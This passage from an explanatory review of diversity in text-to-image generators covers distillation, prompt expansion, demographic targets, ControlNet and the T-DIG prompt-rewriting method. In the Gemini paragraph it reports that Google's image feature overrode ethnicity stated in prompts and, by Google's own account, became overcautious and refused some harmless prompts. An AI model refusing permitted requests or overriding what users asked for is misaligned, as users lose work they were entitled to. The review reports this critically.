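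Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, looked for the step at which SDXL's students lose variety. At each step, they worked out the finished image each model was heading towards. The students settled the composition in their first step, while SDXL took about 30 per cent of its steps. Gandikota and Bau then used SDXL for the first step and a student trained with DMD for the remaining three.

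| | Average DreamSim distance | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.337 | 12.74 | 9.22 |
| Student | 0.264 | 15.52 | 0.64 |
| SDXL for the first step, then the student | 0.350 | 10.79 | 0.64 |

Using SDXL for one step restored the lost variety and added almost no time, though the developer must keep both models in memory. The evidence that the combination is more diverse than SDXL itself is weaker. The DreamSim figures come from only five prompts, with 100 images each, and the combination beat SDXL on three of them. The combination was also most varied when SDXL's single step used almost no guidance, so some of its lead could come from weaker early guidance.

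Skipping the student's first step also made the images more varied but lowered their quality somewhat. The student's later steps can evidently preserve differences between seeds if the first step doesn't remove them.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, repeated the test on a newer model with more prompts. They generated ten images for each of 100 prompts and measured diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between embeddings from DINOv3, an image-recognition network. For a four-step student distilled from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, using the base model for the first step raised diversity from 0.214 to 0.312. Diversity rose for 98 of the 100 prompts, and using the base model for further steps added little.

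They also developed a repair, ReSeed, that doesn't need the base model after training. During the first step only, it adds a fixed list of numbers to the output of each block in the student's network. Training adjusts these numbers so that the student's first step ends close to where the base model would be at the same noise level.

| Model | Base | Student | Student with ReSeed |
|---|---|---|---|
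| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.269 | 0.214 | 0.294 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.283 | 0.236 | 0.328 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.242 | 0.158 | 0.234 |

Distillation reduced these models' measured diversity by between 17 and 35 per cent. ReSeed restored most of the lost diversity on FLUX.1-dev and raised the other two models above their original levels. On FLUX.1-dev, it increases the number of parameters by 0.002 per cent and the time per image by about 0.25 per cent. The added parameters are the same for every seed, so they can only increase variety by changing how the network responds to the noise it already receives.

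FID also improved on all three models, but the preference scores HPS and PickScore fell slightly. CLIP scores fell on the two Stable Diffusion models and rose on FLUX.1-dev.

Preference scores would not have revealed the loss of diversity, because all three students outscored their base models. The student of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, for example, had an HPS of 0.309, compared with 0.290 for its base model. A developer who chose between a student and its base model by average preference would pick the less varied one each time.

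Other developers change the distillation itself. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis*, train the first step to match a target taken from the base model and use DMD only for the later steps. In tests by Tang and colleagues, this method, called DP-DMD, almost matched ReSeed on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, it raised diversity to 0.282 but worsened FID from 37.4 to 43.3. *Phased DMD* (2025) presents another variant that preserved more variety than ordinary DMD in a test with 21 short prompts. The base models were still the most varied, and the gain on Qwen-Image was marginal.

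Handing back the first step can't help a one-step generator because, as Yadav and colleagues point out, it has no later steps to take over. So their method, STRIDE, disturbs the network's internal features instead.

### Why the rankings disagree

Some newer models are more diverse than older ones. Imagen 3 came above Imagen 2.5 in the human ranking by Albuquerque and colleagues. Tang and colleagues found Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium more diverse than Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, with a better FID and a higher CLIP score. But they ran the newer model at a guidance scale of 4.5 and the older one at 7, so the difference in diversity may come from guidance.

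The results differ partly because the studies compare different models. FLUX.1-dev had the lowest Does-it score of four models, while the related Flux 1.1 was in the top group of the human ranking. These results don't conflict, because the two are separate models and were compared with different sets of models.

The choice of prompts can also reverse how two models rank on diversity. When Kwon and colleagues tested DAVE, unmodified FLUX.1-dev had a higher Vendi score than Stable Diffusion 3.5 on ImageNet labels but a lower one on COCO captions. Damaged images may have inflated Stable Diffusion 3.5's score on the captions.

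The measures differ as well. DreamSim responds to many kinds of visual difference, while the human raters counted the values of one named attribute. The Does-it score is also based on named attributes, but it is higher when the values are more evenly balanced, so it can rank two sets in the opposite order to the raters' count. For example, if apples can have four colours, a set with five red apples and one each of green, yellow and brown shows all four colours and scores 0.75, while a set with three red, three green and two yellow shows only three colours but scores 0.83.

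Guidance can't explain the decline that Astolfi and colleagues found, because they compared the models across a wide range of guidance scales. It could explain the decline in DIMCIM, where guidance changed a single model's diversity by more than the gap between models. The human ranking covers different models and measures diversity differently, so it can't confirm or refute either result.

None of these comparisons between generations includes a model released in 2026. Even Tang and colleagues' measurements from October 2026 cover image generators from 2024. GenOlympiad covers more recent commercial generators, such as GPT-Image-2.5, but scores them on how well they meet the prompt's requirements, not on how much their images vary. Khanuja and colleagues measured diversity on FLUX.2 [klein] to test a way of rewriting prompts, not to compare the model with its predecessors. It is therefore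 uncertain whether the decline has continued, especially for commercial models. Astolfi and colleagues left those out because testing them is very expensive and sometimes impossible. If a service doesn't let researchers change the guidance scale, they can measure its generator at only one setting, which isn't enough to draw a frontier.

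## Who should decide what varies: the model, the prompt or the user?

Even if newer generators vary less by default, a developer can still get varied pictures by varying the prompts. "Two greyhounds in a snowy park" and "a pencil drawing of two terriers in a park" give different images even when changing the seed makes little difference. If the generator follows prompts reliably, its lack of variety may not matter much, because a language model can write varied prompts. But the language model then determines which breeds appear, and the user may never learn which ones it left out.

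### Putting the variety in the prompt

In prompt expansion, a language model turns a short prompt into several detailed ones, and the generator makes an image from each. The images then follow the distribution

p(image | short prompt) = Σ p(detailed prompt | short prompt) · p(image | detailed prompt)

where the sum runs over the detailed prompts. The language model supplies the first factor and the generator the second. If the generator always returned the same image for a given prompt, 20 different prompts could still give 20 different images.

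In *The Intricate Dance of Prompt Complexity, Quality, Diversity, and Consistency*, Zhang, Courville and colleagues (2026) measured how prompt length and prompt expansion affect the images. They took a million pictures from CC12M and had a language model, Gemma 3, caption each one at four lengths, from one word to about eight. They sampled 5,000 captions of each length and generated 20 images per caption. For the expansion test, Gemma 3 rewrote each caption as 20 different sentences of around 30 words, one for each image. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The consistency score is the share of simple questions about the prompt that a VQA model answers correctly, much as in TIFA.

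| Median words in caption | Vendi, original | Vendi, expanded | Consistency, original | Consistency, expanded | Aesthetic score, original | Aesthetic score, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.60 | 14.67 | 0.924 | 0.847 | 5.01 | 5.24 |
| 2 | 5.49 | 12.11 | 0.840 | 0.749 | 5.16 | 5.23 |
| 5 | 4.29 | 9.14 | 0.800 | 0.743 | 5.02 | 5.11 |
| 8 | 3.97 | 7.67 | 0.762 | 0.708 | 4.98 | 5.07 |

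Longer captions lowered both diversity and consistency. Prompt expansion also makes prompts longer, but it raises diversity because each image gets a different long prompt. Expansion gave the highest diversity and aesthetic scores of all the methods tested, including CADS, interval guidance and adaptive projected guidance. The gain was large even for Infinity, a generator that builds images token by token. Without expansion, its 20 images were only about as diverse as two completely different images.

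Users would want some of the fall in diversity, since a detailed prompt permits fewer pictures. To see how much variety was missing, Zhang and colleagues searched the collection for real pictures that suited each caption. For "Building", the real pictures had a Vendi score of 15.9 and the generated ones 8.7. For "Golden domes and buildings against a clear sky", the scores were 8.5 and 4.4. The real pictures also became less varied as the caption grew more specific, but the generated ones had only about half their variety in both cases.

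With captions of up to 100 words, the diversity of the images stopped falling at around 30 words for most models, while consistency kept falling. The researchers suggest that the generators couldn't follow all the added details.

Expansion reduces consistency, and other methods can add a little variety with less loss. On eight-word captions, consistency fell by about 0.015 for each point expansion added to the Vendi score. With adaptive projected guidance, it fell by only about 0.001 per point, but the total gain was just 1.3 points, compared with 3.7 for expansion. Expanded prompts also made images less like real ones, as measured by precision, probably because the language model added details that real pictures of the subject seldom have.

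Zhang and colleagues also offer a reason why short prompts give too little variety. Developers now train many generators partly on long, machine-written captions, so a one-word prompt is unfamiliar. To draw "cat" properly, a model that has learned only "white cat" and "black cat" must mix the scores for the two:

score for "cat" = share(white) · score for "white cat" + share(black) · score for "black cat"

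Each share is the probability that a noisy picture at that point came from that kind of cat. A diffusion model learns the scores but not the shares. In a toy experiment with one cluster for each kind of animal, guidance at w = 3 sent almost all the "cat" samples to the empty space between the white and black clusters. Their Vendi score was 1.03, compared with 1.82 for the training data.

The opposite task, drawing "black dog" after training only on single words such as "black" and "dog", went much better at w = 3. Without guidance, however, "cat" came closer to its correct distribution than "black dog" did. The toy experiment therefore shows a problem with guiding short prompts, but does not show that they are harder in general.

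### When the language model fills in the details

Prompt expansion lets the language model choose details such as breed, age and setting. If it writes "golden retriever" into 14 of 20 prompts, 14 of the 20 images will show golden retrievers, even if the generator would have drawn the breeds evenly on its own. Zhang and colleagues warn that for a prompt such as "a doctor" or "a CEO", the language model can write a stereotype into the prompt. Expansion can also override what the user wants. Someone who asks for "a simple icon of a bird" may want the plain, typical bird that expansion avoids.

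Users could write the varied prompts themselves, but only for options they can think of. One participant in the T-DIG study asked for a golden mechanical butterfly in different materials and most liked a stained-glass version, "an option I wouldn't have thought of". Somebody other than the user has to supply such options, and a poor choice can do harm.

In February 2024, the image feature in Google's Gemini app varied people's ethnicity even where the prompt had already settled it. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world (Raghavan, 2024, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*). Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want people of only one ethnicity. But Gizmodo (2024) reported pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, as well as an apparent refusal to draw white people.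 Google stopped the app from generating images of people about three weeks after launch, following criticism from Elon Musk and others (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and the model had become so cautious that it refused some harmless prompts. He did not say whether the tuning rewrote prompts or changed the model's weights, so the episode isn't clear evidence against prompt expansion, but it does show that the right amount of variety depends on the prompt. "Someone walking a dog" leaves ethnicity open, "a white veterinarian with a dog" states it, and "a Viking" largely settles it by historical context. The tuning would have looked successful in tests that used only open prompts like the first.

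Developers can also build a demographic target into the generator. Khanuja and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Miao and colleagues that uses reinforcement learning to fine-tune a generator for diversity, including demographic coverage. A proportion such as "half women" can only be measured across a set of images, so the reward for this kind of target has to be based on a set. Someone must choose the proportion before training. For pictures of doctors, it could be an equal split, the proportion in the whole population, or the proportion among doctors in a particular country. These are all defensible choices that can lead to very different images.

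Whoever prepares the reward, usually the developer, decides what varies. Users see only the result and can change it only by asking for something more specific. A fixed proportion would also repeat Gemini's mistake if training applied it to historical prompts.

### Fixing the layout and leaving the rest open

A user may want to fix one property and let everything else vary. ControlNet, which Zhang, Rao and Agrawala introduced in 2023, lets the user supply a condition besides the prompt, such as a depth map or a human pose. A depth map can fix where two dogs stand, while the seed determines their breeds and the weather. *Lay2Story* (2025) describes a generator for illustrated stories that lets users choose whether to specify the layout.

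Any such condition reduces the total variety, because that is its purpose. What matters is whether it removes more than the user asked for. Let H be the entropy of the images for a prompt, the quantity behind the Vendi score, and let A be a property that one can read off the image, such as its layout. Then

H(image) = H(A) + H(image | A)

The second term is the average variety left once the property is known. Fixing A should remove the first term and leave the second. For example, suppose the prompt allows four equally likely layouts, each with eight equally likely combinations of breed and weather, for 32 possible images. A control that fixes only the layout leaves eight of them. If a control leaves only two, it has also narrowed the breeds or the weather.

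Properties of an image can depend on one another, so it is not always a fault when controlling one changes others. If the user asks for snow, fewer pictures should show people sunbathing. A fair test would compare the controlled images with the base model's ordinary images that have the requested property.

Khanuja and colleagues write that conditioning methods such as ControlNet reduce variation, especially at large guidance scales. A comparison would be needed to tell how much of that reduction comes from the layout the user asked for and how much is unwanted.

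### Keeping one character across scenes

Illustrated stories need a more demanding kind of control, because the same character must appear in different places and poses. *One-Prompt-One-Story* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the character consistent without training the generator. A user supplies a description of the character, such as "a watercolor of a cute kitten", and a list of scenes. The method joins them into one long prompt, instead of using a separate prompt for each scene as is usual. The text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into numerical embeddings, then encodes every scene in the context of the same character. In the kitten example, this reduced the average distance between the scenes' embeddings from 71 to 46.

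By itself, the long prompt blends the scenes together. For each image, the program therefore strengthens the wanted scene and weakens the others. It splits the embeddings into components with strengths σ, using singular value decomposition, and rescales them:

- wanted scene: σ ← β · exp(ασ) · σ
- each unwanted scene: σ ← β′ · exp(−α′σ) · σ

The constants are positive, so the strongest components change most. Then, in the layers that link the picture to the prompt, the program adds a second copy of the prompt's features with the scenes set to zero, which gives the description of the kitten more weight.

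Liu and colleagues tested the method on SDXL with 200 sets of prompts. They compared it with IP-Adapter, which copies the character from a reference image, and with StoryDiffusion and ConsiStory (*Training-Free Consistent Text-to-Image Generation*, 2024), which both share the generator's internal features between images. To compare the characters alone, they replaced the backgrounds with noise before measuring the DreamSim distance.

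| Method | CLIP score for matching the prompt | DreamSim distance between characters |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.907 | 0.529 |
| IP-Adapter | 0.846 | 0.146 |
| ConsiStory | 0.877 | 0.319 |
| StoryDiffusion | 0.888 | 0.321 |
| One-Prompt-One-Story | 0.894 | 0.199 |

One-Prompt-One-Story kept characters more consistent than ConsiStory and StoryDiffusion did, and its images matched their prompts better. IP-Adapter's characters were the most consistent, but Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to its repeated poses and layouts. Removing the background before scoring doesn't remove the effect of pose, so a kitten that always sits the same way gets a better identity score than one that sits, runs and sleeps.

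When asked to choose the best method for identity, prompt consistency and variety, people picked One-Prompt-One-Story in 48.6 per cent of cases, StoryDiffusion in 29.8 and IP-Adapter in 8.6. Because the question combined all three qualities, the votes don't measure how varied the poses were. The main results include no score for variety in pose or setting either.

Other work suggests that keeping a character the same across images tends to make their compositions similar too. ConsiStory needed extra strategies to vary the layout. The later method StorySync (2025) includes a step called Base Layout Interpolation to keep the images diverse "despite the consistency constraints".

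### Letting the user name what should vary

T-DIG, Khanuja and colleagues' prompt-rewriting method from October 2026, combines prompt expansion with a request from the user. The user types a prompt, looks at the ordinary images, then chooses what should vary, such as "dog breeds" or "camera angle", and how strongly. A language model writes a prompt for each new image, changing the named property and keeping the rest of the wording as close to the original as it can. The user can accept the set or ask for another change. T-DIG can also write editing instructions for existing images.

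The generator stays the same, and only the language model needs training. For each request, the language model writes several sets of four prompts. The program generates the images and gives each set the reward

D − 2 · (loss of prompt consistency) − 0.1 · (excess length) − 0.05 · (loss of preference score)

D is the normalised Vendi score computed from TPIPS, so it measures variety only in the named property. The program subtracts a penalty when an image scores below the average of the generator's ordinary images for the same prompt, so the language model isn't penalised for prompts that the generator already handles badly. GRPO then makes the higher-scoring sets of prompts more probable. All the images in a set start from the same noise, so their differences come from the text.

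To test T-DIG on real requests, Khanuja and colleagues hired participants to use it and collected 405 prompts, each paired with a requested property, from 58 people. The next table gives D, which runs from 0 to 1, for sets of four images. The "untrained" column shows results for the same language model with the same instructions but without the training.

| Generator | Ordinary sampling | CADS | Untrained | T-DIG | T-DIG's change in VQAScore |
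|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0.124 | 0.293 | 0.268 | 0.379 | −3.3% |
| SD 3.5 Large | 0.202 | 0.284 | 0.283 | 0.346 | −0.3% |
| SD 3.5 Medium | 0.211 | 0.298 | 0.290 | 0.359 | +1.6% |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 0.143 | 0.276 | 0.281 | 0.395 | −5.1% |

On Qwen-Image, T-DIG's score corresponds to about 2.1 effectively different images out of four, compared with 1.4 for ordinary sampling. An untrained language model already did about as well as CADS, and training roughly doubled its gain over ordinary sampling. The generators that initially varied least gained the most, and all four ended at similar levels. This supports the idea that prompts can make up for a generator's lack of variety.

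The training made less difference to human raters. They found T-DIG's images more varied than the untrained version's, and at least as faithful to the prompt, for 48 to 58 per cent of requests. The remainder includes ties and split votes. When raters compared T-DIG with ordinary sampling, the figure was 57 to 83 per cent.

Since T-DIG changes only the prompt, it also works with commercial generators whose weights are secret. A language model trained with Qwen-Image raised D by 0.27 on GPT Image 2, while asking GPT-5.5 for varied prompts raised it by 0.19. However, T-DIG lowered HPSv3, a preference score, by 9 per cent. The test used only 50 prompts.

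T-DIG divides the decision between the user and the language model. The user names the property to vary, or picks one that a vision-language model suggests based on the first images, but the language model chooses the values. One participant asked for people of different races and noticed that two of the four women were Asian. Khanuja and colleagues acknowledge that requests about ethnicity or gender can counter a uniform default but can also produce stereotypes. Every property the user doesn't name still depends on the generator's defaults.

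### Can one property change without the others?

The evidence suggests that better methods can partly separate one property from the rest, but none has shown a clean separation.

One-Prompt-One-Story gives some support for controlling the character and the scene separately. Its last step, which adds weight to the character's description, reduced the distance between characters from 0.254 to 0.199, while the CLIP score for matching each scene barely changed, from 0.899 to 0.894. A kitten, for example, could look more consistent across images and still appear in the right places. But the CLIP score can stay steady even if the kitten has the same pose in every image.

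T-DIG's users had mixed success in controlling what varied. One participant asked for a street musician in different styles of clothing, and the clothes changed while the guitar and the city stayed the same. Another asked for variation in a woman's expression and the colours of her clothes, but her hair colour changed too. A request for different artistic styles changed the outfits instead. Several participants couldn't get the camera angle to change at all, which Khanuja and colleagues attribute to the generators. One wanted a lot of variety in a chef's race and gender and little in the outfit, but T-DIG has only one setting for the strength of variation.

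General measures of diversity don't show how often unrequested changes occur. T-DIG also raises diversity as measured by DreamSim. Some of that increase must come from the requested changes, since a new artistic style alters the whole picture. The rest could be unwanted. On Qwen-Image, CADS added more variety overall than T-DIG but less in the requested property, so T-DIG is more selective.

DIMCIM's separate scores for default variety and requested attributes don't answer the question either, because they don't measure what else changes when a user requests an attribute. TPIPS could, since it can score any property a researcher names. After a request for different clothes, researchers could use it to score the same images for hair colour, pose and setting. But Khanuja and colleagues report TPIPS scores only for the property the user asked to vary.
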